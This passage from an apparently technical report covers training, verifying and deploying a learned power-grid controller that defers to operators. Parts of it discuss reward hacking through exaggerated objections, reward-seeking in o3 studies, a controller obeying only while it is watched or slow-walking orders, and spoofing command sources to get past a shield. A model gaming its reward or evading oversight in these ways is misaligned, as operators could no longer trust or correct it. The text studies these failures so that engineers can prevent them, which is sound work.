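In the voltage study, the program corrected the controller's proposals. To learn when to contest a command, the controller needs to practice carrying out, questioning and passing back commands from an operator. Engineers could provide this practice by adding a simulated operator to an existing grid simulator. Some of the operator's commands should be sound, some mistaken and some unclear.

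The following examples use the grid with three parallel lines, each with a limit of 500 MW, that supply a city.

| Command and situation | What the simulated operator knows | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Open line B while the transfer is 450 MW | The grid will remain N-1 secure | Yield |
| Open line B while the transfer is 900 MW | Nothing more, because the operator has misread the transfer | Contest, then accept the withdrawal |
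| Open line B while the transfer is 900 MW | The job takes ten minutes and the risk is acceptable | Contest, then obey the confirmation |
| "Open the line to the city" | Which of the three lines needs repair | Escalate by asking which line |
| Cut 400 MW of demand as the frequency falls fast | The grid will collapse without the cut | Yield, with any warning at the same time |
| Stop, halfway through a layout change | A technician is about to enter the substation | Stop and start the fallback |

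The controller cannot distinguish the second command from the third, so the correct first response to both has to be the same. If the training set labelled one "contest" and the other "yield", the labels would depend on facts the controller could not observe. It might learn to predict them from accidental clues, such as the time of day, and rely on those clues in the control room. Engineers should label each response using only the information available to the controller at that moment.

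Simulation can show whether a command would overload a line, but not whether the operator had a good reason for it, so experienced operators would have to supply realistic reasons and mistakes for the training examples. Several operators could judge each example separately, and disagreement about whether a command was sound would be a good reason to label it as one to contest. Companies could also use real commands, but the reason for a command is often given only in a phone call, and they may no longer have the recording.

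A useful training set needs a much higher proportion of mistaken commands than a control room produces, or the controller would rarely encounter one. But this inflates the controller's estimate of the chance that a flagged command is harmful. If half the commands in training are mistaken, and the controller flags all of those and 5% of the sound ones, about 95% of its objections are correct, compared with 17% in the earlier example of a real shift. A controller that still reported 95% in the control room would greatly overstate the chance that its objections were correct. Engineers can correct the estimate after training if they know the real share of mistaken commands, and should repeat the correction when conditions change.

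When the controller objects in training, the simulated operator should sometimes withdraw a sound command, confirm a harmful one, reply too late or not reply at all. Otherwise the controller would learn that an objection always solves the problem. If the operator confirms a harmful command, the controller should not lose points for obeying, because the policy requires it to obey. Losing points would teach it that confirmed commands are sometimes worth resisting.

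The controller's objections should be scored on whether the command was really harmful, with a small deduction for the interruption. If the controller were instead rewarded whenever an operator withdrew a command after its objection, more alarming objections would earn the reward more often, whether or not they were accurate. A controller that could write its own messages might then learn to describe a predicted loading of 105% as an imminent collapse. To prevent this, the contingency program should fill in the predicted loading and the deadline, so that the learned part can decide whether to object but cannot change the figures.

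### Why good training scores are not enough

A controller that responded correctly to thousands of such commands would have learned something useful, but it might still behave differently with real operators, because different habits can produce the same score. For example, it might have learned to object to commands that resemble the mistaken ones in the training set, rather than to commands that endanger the grid. The difference would show only when an operator made a new kind of mistake.

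*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) offers some evidence about how far such training carries over. The study tested several ways of reducing misbehaviour in older versions of Anthropic's language model Claude. Training on cases like those in one test improved the score on that test, but not on separate audits. Other kinds of training carried over better. Training a model to advise people about ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did stories about AIs behaving well.

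These results are a reason to train a controller built on a language model on more than drills like the ones in the table. The company could also train it to explain why an operator might confirm a command that fails the N-1 check, or to advise a fictional shift supervisor whose software keeps objecting. This might help it respond sensibly to a command unlike any in the drills, but that is a guess, because the experiments were about ethical behaviour rather than power grids.

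A small neural network that reads only line loads and switch positions cannot learn from stories or principles. Its designers can vary the grids, faults and operators in the simulator, but they cannot explain to it why it should defer. But its limited inputs and actions give it fewer ways to behave unexpectedly than a language model that can write messages and use other software.

Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would give high scores to one behavior and that its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run more often chose the behavior they had been taught would score well.

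In a control room, the user is the operator, and the grader is the program or person that scored the controller in training. The operator usually wants what the grader rewards, but may sometimes confirm a command that the training simulator would have penalised. A controller that had learned to seek a high score from its grader might then evade the order, for example by carrying it out slowly. It might also obey every order in training because obedience scored well, then stop obeying when it had some sign that nobody was scoring it.

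This result applies most directly to language models, which can hold beliefs about who grades them. It came from one older model in an artificial conflict, so it does not show how often a working controller would behave this way. A narrow grid controller holds no such beliefs, but it can still exploit a badly designed score, as in the handover example and the reward for predicted blackouts, and its designers might notice only the good result.

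A company can reduce the damage from both problems by training fewer parts of the deference policy. Fixed software can stop the controller, carry out confirmed commands, and send reserved decisions to the right person. The learned part would then mainly estimate whether a command is harmful and predict when the controller will need help. If it learned either task badly, the operator would receive needless objections or miss useful ones, but the fixed software would still carry out the operator's confirmed commands.

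This division has two drawbacks. A controller that learned the whole policy might adapt better to situations that no fixed rule covers, such as an order that is partly sound and partly dangerous. The learned part also still chooses actions between commands, so it could leave the grid in a condition where the operator's next order is bound to fail the N-1 check. No rule about obeying orders would prevent that.

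## How could anyone verify that the controller will defer correctly?

Dividing a deference policy between fixed software and a learned part also makes it easier to check. Engineers can examine nearly everything the fixed software could do. The learned part must respond to more grid conditions than anyone could list, so most evidence about it has to come from tests and experience in the control room.

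### What to check

Engineers need to define the controller's deference through properties specific enough that a log entry could prove them false. "The controller defers to the operator" is too vague to test.

| Property | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| After a stop command, the controller issues no further action | Fixed code |
| No command waits longer than its stated time limit | Fixed code |
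| A confirmed command goes ahead unless a protection rule blocks it | Fixed code |
| A command that disables protection goes to a second person | Fixed code and a complete list of such commands |
| The controller objects to most harmful commands | Learned judgement |
| A reasonable share of its objections are justified | Learned judgement |
| It hands over problems it cannot solve while there is still time | Learned judgement |

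Even the simplest property needs careful wording. Suppose the controller sends a signal to a breaker a tenth of a second before the operator presses stop. The breaker may open after the stop even though the controller behaved correctly. The property should therefore limit the messages the controller sends and set a deadline, for example that it sends none more than 50 milliseconds after the stop command arrives.

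A company can enforce the first four properties with a gateway, a small program between the controller and the switches. The gateway might have four modes (idle, waiting for an answer, carrying out a command, and stopped) and respond to six kinds of event, such as a confirmation or a timeout. That makes 24 combinations, which engineers can check one by one. Handling several commands at once creates many more, but software called a model checker can work through millions. The learned controller could crash or send nonsense without breaking the stop property, as long as none of its messages can take the gateway out of the stopped mode.

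The gateway can also enforce time limits. If the controller has not finished checking a routine command after five seconds, the gateway carries out the command and alerts the operator that the check was incomplete.

No gateway can determine whether an objection was justified. If the operator withdraws an order after an objection, the order never takes effect, so the log doesn't show whether it would have done harm. Someone has to simulate the order afterwards, ask the operator why they gave it, and make a judgement.

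### Checking each action with a shield

A shield is a separate check that blocks or replaces a controller's proposed action if the action would break a stated limit. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, from April 2026, tested one on simulated grids. At each step, the learned controller could propose disconnecting one line or doing nothing. The shield simulated the grid one step ahead, and if any line's load would exceed 98% of its limit, it vetoed the action and the controller did nothing in that step. The paper also describes a shield that searches for the safe action closest to the proposed one, but the appendix gives doing nothing as the replacement.

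The study compared a "flat" program, which chose grid actions directly, with a hierarchical one, in which a learned layer chose a goal for the grid's layout and a second layer carried it out. In the hardest tests, a line failed on a grid with 14 substations, and the programs had to keep the grid running for 200 steps. The table gives averages over 20 tests.

| Program | Steps survived | Highest line loading | Vetoes |
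|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, no shield | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Flat, with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical, with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the flat program's survival time but did not keep lines within their limits. The paper presents safety under the shield as independent of the learned program's quality, but this result contradicts that. A shield can only veto actions. When an outage has already overloaded a line, every available action may fail the check, and doing nothing leaves the overload in place. The shield also simulates only one step, so it misses actions that cause trouble an hour later.

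The programs had trained only on the small grid, but every version, including the flat program without a shield, survived all 200 steps on the larger grid from the 2021 competition. The flat program's highest loading was 88%, compared with 87% for the shielded hierarchical program, whose shield made about 12 vetoes per test. The test was too easy to show whether the shield was useful.

Checking one proposed action is quick, but finding a good replacement can take much longer. *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) compares two ways of choosing among almost 67,000 actions on a grid with 36 substations. Simulating the candidate actions took an average of 184 milliseconds per step, while the paper's own method, which uses a neural network to predict the risk of overload, took 0.9 milliseconds. Either is fast enough for a decision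 every five minutes, but simulation would become much slower if the shield also checked every contingency or looked several steps ahead. Using the neural network as the shield would save that time, but someone would then have to verify the network, because it is also a learned program.

### When the operator's own command fails the check

A shield should automatically veto the controller's proposals, but not the operator's commands. Replacing a command with no action would be a refusal, even if the operator had confirmed the command. When a command fails the shield's check, the shield should instead produce an objection. If the operator then confirms the command, it should go ahead unless a separate protection system blocks it.

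The shield should compare the outcome of each action with the outcome of doing nothing, as a contingency check should in an emergency. Otherwise, a shield with a 98% threshold would reject an action that reduced a line's load from 130% of its limit to 105%.

The shield also needs reliable information about who issued each command. The gateway should label each command with its source, because a learned program that could label its own proposals as the operator's orders might learn in training that this gets them past the shield. Recommendations need checking before the operator sees them and again just before they take effect, since the grid may have changed in between. If the second check fails, the controller should ask the operator again.

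### Proving limits on a neural network's output

Formal verification aims to prove in advance that a neural network's output will stay within limits for every input in a given range. Suppose a tiny network sets a power plant's output according to demand, *x*, which can be anywhere from 60 to 100 MW. The plant's limit is 120 MW. The network calculates two intermediate values and adds them:

*a* = the larger of 0 and 2*x* − 100

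*b* = the larger of 0 and 100 − *x*

output = *a* + *b*

Over the whole range of demand, *a* is at most 100 and *b* is at most 40, so the output cannot exceed 140 MW. This bound is above the plant's limit, so it does not prove that the network is safe. It is too high because *a* and *b* reach their maximums at different demands, 100 MW and 60 MW respectively.

A verifier can get a better bound by splitting the range. For demand between 60 and 80 MW, *a* is at most 60 and *b* at most 40, so the output is at most 100 MW. For demand between 80 and 100 MW, *a* is at most 100 and *b* at most 20, so the output is at most 120 MW. The output stays within the limit in both halves, which completes the proof.

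A leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, also splits ranges, but it bounds each calculation with straight lines instead of single numbers, which gives tighter results. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that it can process tens of thousands of these smaller ranges at once. It supports many types of network, including the transformers that language models use, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). But it can return "unknown" as well as "true" or "false", as *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) notes. A company can't treat an unknown result as proof that the network is safe, though it isn't evidence of danger either.

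### How large a network can people verify?

In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) presented what they believed was the first framework of this kind for power systems. They demonstrated it on grids of up to 162 buses, the points in a grid model where lines, plants and customers connect. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) reached 793 buses. Their networks had three hidden layers of up to 250 units each. The version they could verify most fully was the one that predicted the voltage at every bus from the demand on the grid.

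The researchers trained some networks normally and others with a penalty on the worst case that a fast verifier could not rule out. They used the full verifier to calculate how far voltages could go outside the permitted range for any demand between 60% and 100% of nominal. The table gives these violations as a percentage of normal voltage. The test results are for networks trained with the penalty.

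| Grid | Worst violation in 5,000 tests | Proven maximum, ordinary training | Proven maximum, training with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0% | 344% | 13% |
| 118 buses | 2% | 132% | 38% |
| 300 buses | 8% | 273% | 37% |
| 793 buses | 5% | 5,300% | 35% |

On the largest grid, the true worst-case voltage is between 5% and 35% outside the permitted range. Training with the penalty greatly improved what the verifier could prove, but a 35% violation would be disastrous, so the proof does not show that the network is safe to use. Giraud and colleagues could rule out line overloads only on the 57-bus grid.

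Other researchers search for the worst case instead of trying to rule it out. In *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025) trained networks to decide which lines to switch off to reduce wildfire risk. They then looked for the demand patterns in which those decisions would cut off the most customers, even after generators had adjusted to limit the damage. With their largest network, which had almost 10 million parameters, the search on a 118-bus grid found a case in which 42% more load was lost than in the worst of 100 random tests. On a 24-bus grid, the loss was 2.6 times as large as in the worst random test. Even worse cases could exist, because this method cannot show that it has found every failure.

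None of these networks received commands from an operator, so the results do not show that anyone can verify deference. Engineers could use a verifier to check whether a controller objects to every command that would leave a line at more than 120% of its limit after a single failure. But Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini point out in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations* that people have to write such properties by hand, and that verification is NP-complete, so the time it takes can grow extremely fast with the size of the network. If engineers can define a property that precisely, ordinary code can usually enforce it. For example, a contingency program could object to commands that break the 120% limit without any learning.

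Verification would be more useful for finding erratic behaviour between the cases engineers have tested. For example, a 1% change in one meter reading should not switch the controller from a confident objection to no objection. A verifier could check for such jumps around thousands of recorded grid states, but finding none would rule them out only for those states and small changes to them.

### Why a proof about the model may not hold for the grid

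A network's predictions can violate the laws of physics. On the 793-bus grid, the penalised network's predictions matched demand at individual loads to only about 85% for active power and 72% for reactive power. A proof about its predicted voltages therefore doesn't limit the real grid's voltages. The network's only input was demand, so the proof doesn't cover the same grid with a line out of service.

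*Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model* (Parker, 2026) describes a search for disagreements between a neural network and the power flow equations on a 14-bus grid. In 64 of 90 attempts, Parker found a case where the network predicted a voltage above the lower limit of 94% of normal, but the equations gave 90% or less. In one case, changing a single generator's voltage setting by 4 percentage points was enough to cause such an error. A shield that relied on this network would have approved an unsafe action. The inputs were often near the edge of the permitted range, and Parker suggests that more training examples there could make the network more reliable.

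Even the exact equations can give the wrong answer if the grid model contains errors. In the Iberian blackout, some plants disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed, so a proof that assumed they would follow the rules would not have applied.

Any guarantee also covers only the failures on the company's list. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) presents a way to certify how often a fast screening method misses an overload, but the certificate applies only to failures the company monitors. The paper's main results leave out failures that split the grid in two, which were about 5% of cases on a 300-bus grid. The certified rate still held when the researchers counted all of those cases as violations.

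### Testing with real operators

How useful an objection is depends partly on who reads it, so some tests need real operators. Air traffic control offers a good model. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) gave two programs a version of the simulator exam that trainee controllers take at NATS, Britain's main air traffic service. Developers could practise on about 30 exercises, but the exam exercises were kept secret. Instructors watched each program handle three half-hour runs and wrote a report on each, and a separate assessor decided the final grades.

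Both programs kept aircraft the required distance apart throughout, yet both failed on safety. Instructors wanted aircraft to stay apart even if a pilot responded late or the weather changed, and the programs' instructions did not always ensure that. After revisions, one program passed in planning, coordination and general control but failed again on safety. Neither program was a learned controller, but the exam could be used to test one. A grid controller that never overloaded a line could likewise fail for repeatedly leaving the grid one failure away from a blackout.

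At least seven instructors scored each of 19 runs, some performed by software and some by human trainees. Their agreement was 0.64, where 1 is complete agreement, and they were at least as consistent when judging software as when judging trainees. That much agreement is enough to identify clear weaknesses, but a borderline result could depend on who was grading. The exam also left out communication and human factors, which a test of deference would have to include.

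A grid company could run three kinds of session:

- **Wrong commands.** The trainer gives the operator a misprinted switching schedule or a false phone report, so that the operator gives a harmful order in good faith. Simply telling the operator to enter a wrong command would test whether the controller objects, but not how the operator responds to the objection.
- **Sound commands that look wrong.** The operator has a good reason that the controller cannot observe, such as a warning from a repair crew. This tests whether an objection makes operators abandon correct decisions.
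- **Failed controllers.** The controller freezes, stops halfway through a layout change or recommends something harmful, and the operator has to notice and take over.

Most sessions should contain no fault, or operators will learn to expect one. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) also suggests comparing an assistant with simpler tools and testing what people have learned after each task, which could show whether operators rely on it too much.

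A fairly small test can sometimes settle whether contesting a command is better than refusing it. Suppose operators withdraw 40 of 50 harmful commands after an objection. The estimate for *q*, the chance that they correct a harmful command, is then 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. With the losses from the earlier example, contesting would have an expected loss between 6.0 and 10.4, compared with 16 for refusing, so contesting is better across the whole interval. The uncertainty would be greater if the 50 commands came from only five operators, because one careless person could account for most of the mistakes.

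### How many trials are enough?

Showing that failures are very rare takes many more trials. If the controller fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. In the shield study, the hierarchical program passed all 20 of its hardest tests, but its real failure rate under those conditions could still be about 3 ÷ 20, or 15%.

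To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the company needs about 47,000 in total. A computer can test 30,000 stop commands overnight at one per second. If each trial is a half-hour exercise with an operator, 30,000 trials would take 15,000 hours, or more than nine years of one person's working time.

Collecting evidence from normal operation is even slower. If a control room handles 400 commands a day and 1% of them are dangerous, it handles four dangerous commands a day. Collecting 30,000 of them would take more than 20 years, and the grid and the controller would both have changed long before then.

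An average failure rate can also hide failures in rare emergencies. If 1% of 30,000 randomly chosen trials are emergencies, only 300 trials test how the controller handles them. With no failures in any trial, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 overall but 1 in 100 for emergencies. A company should therefore set a separate target for emergencies and run enough emergency trials to meet it.

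Simulators can produce emergencies in any number, but the trials may not be independent. Suppose engineers create 30,000 trials by making 100 small variations on each of 300 storms. If a controller handles one version of a storm well, it will probably handle the others too. A common approximation for the number of independent trials that such a set is worth is:

effective trials = total trials ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

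Here *m* is the number of variations per storm and *r* is the correlation between their results. If *r* is 0.5, the 30,000 trials give about as much information as 600 independent ones, and the upper bound is 1 in 200. Engineers can't estimate *r* from trials without failures, so they have to assume a value. Adding new kinds of storm helps much more than adding variations of the same storms.

Engineers can also train a second program to look for failures. In *Automating Power Networks*, Pan, Lee and Zhang trained simulated opponents to attack winning programs from the grid competitions. The opponents learned to exploit each program's weaknesses, and training against such an opponent made one of the programs more robust. Testing with a trained opponent finds problems faster than random testing, but the 3 ÷ *n* formula does not apply because the opponent's attacks are not a random sample of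 what the grid will face.

### From the simulator to the control room

No single test is enough to show that the controller will defer correctly, so a company should increase the controller's authority in stages. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey about running computer networks, describes a similar sequence of tests that starts with written questions and recorded cases, continues with simulators and a live test system, and ends with a limited release that people can undo.

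| Stage | What the controller may do | What the company can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | Record what it would have done or said, without showing it to operators | How many objections reviewers consider justified |
| Advice | Show objections and recommendations | How operators respond to them |
| Narrow control | Adjust a few devices within fixed limits | Whether stops and fallbacks work on real equipment |

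Shadow operation is safe, but operators never see the controller's objections, so it provides no evidence about how they would respond. Because the controller's proposed actions have no effect on the grid, engineers have to simulate what those actions would have done. Reviewers should also examine a random sample of commands that drew no objection, because a log of objections does not include dangers the controller missed.

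Project Bluebird, the research programme behind the air traffic exam, has gone through some of these stages. Aerospace America reports that it began with trials on historical flight records and planned live trials for 2026. According to CANSO, the air navigation industry's trade association, the project's agents failed their first live trial. The team concluded that the main problem was a lack of processing power, and decided to improve the code and repeat the test later in the year. The simulator exams had not exposed this problem, which is a good argument for a live stage without control.

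*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) outlines laboratory tests followed by a control-room pilot at the CERN physics laboratory, in which the assistant cannot take control actions. Operators would mark each suggestion as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and the software would compare their commands with its advice. A grid company could use the same kind of records, though a disagreement does not show whether the operator or the software was wrong.

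TenneT's GridOptions tool for power grids is at the advice stage, with a restricted list of plans. Yokogawa went further at the Fadhili gas plant, introducing its learned controllers in three phases.

For narrow control, a grid company might start by letting the controller adjust three transformers, one step at a time, when the grid has plenty of spare capacity. The company could add devices after several months without a serious problem. But by the 3 ÷ *n* rule, even 1,000 adjustments without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 330.

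### Logs, updates and moving back a stage

Every stage needs a record of each command, objection, override and shield veto, along with the data the controller had at the time, the operator's reply and the result. Al-Refai and colleagues recommend logs that reveal tampering and a version number for each policy. Without the version number, investigators might blame the current controller for an earlier version's mistake. The logs also let engineers compare the controller's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in operation, in case it has learned to score well in tests without deferring correctly in operation.

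Retraining creates a new controller, so earlier trials are not direct evidence about it. After every update, the company should rerun the automated tests, add exercises that the developers have never seen, and return the controller to shadow operation for a while. This is a reason to update the learned part only a few times a year. Changes to the grid, such as a new power plant or different protection settings, can also make old results unreliable, even if the controller stays the same.

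The company should write down its reasons for moving back a stage before it needs them. It might choose these:

- If the controller sends any message after a stop, it returns to the simulator at once.
- If fewer than one in ten objections prove justified over a month, it returns to shadow operation.
- If operators approve more than a fifth of the wrong recommendations in simulator exercises, it stops making recommendations until they have retrained.
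- If shield vetoes double without a change in the weather or the grid, it loses direct control while engineers investigate.

These numbers are only starting points, and small samples can mislead. If operators raise 30 objections a month and 17% are justified on average, the justified share will fall below one in ten by chance in roughly one month in ten. Moving back unnecessarily usually does little harm, though, so a shift supervisor should be able to order it immediately, while moving forward should require a formal review.
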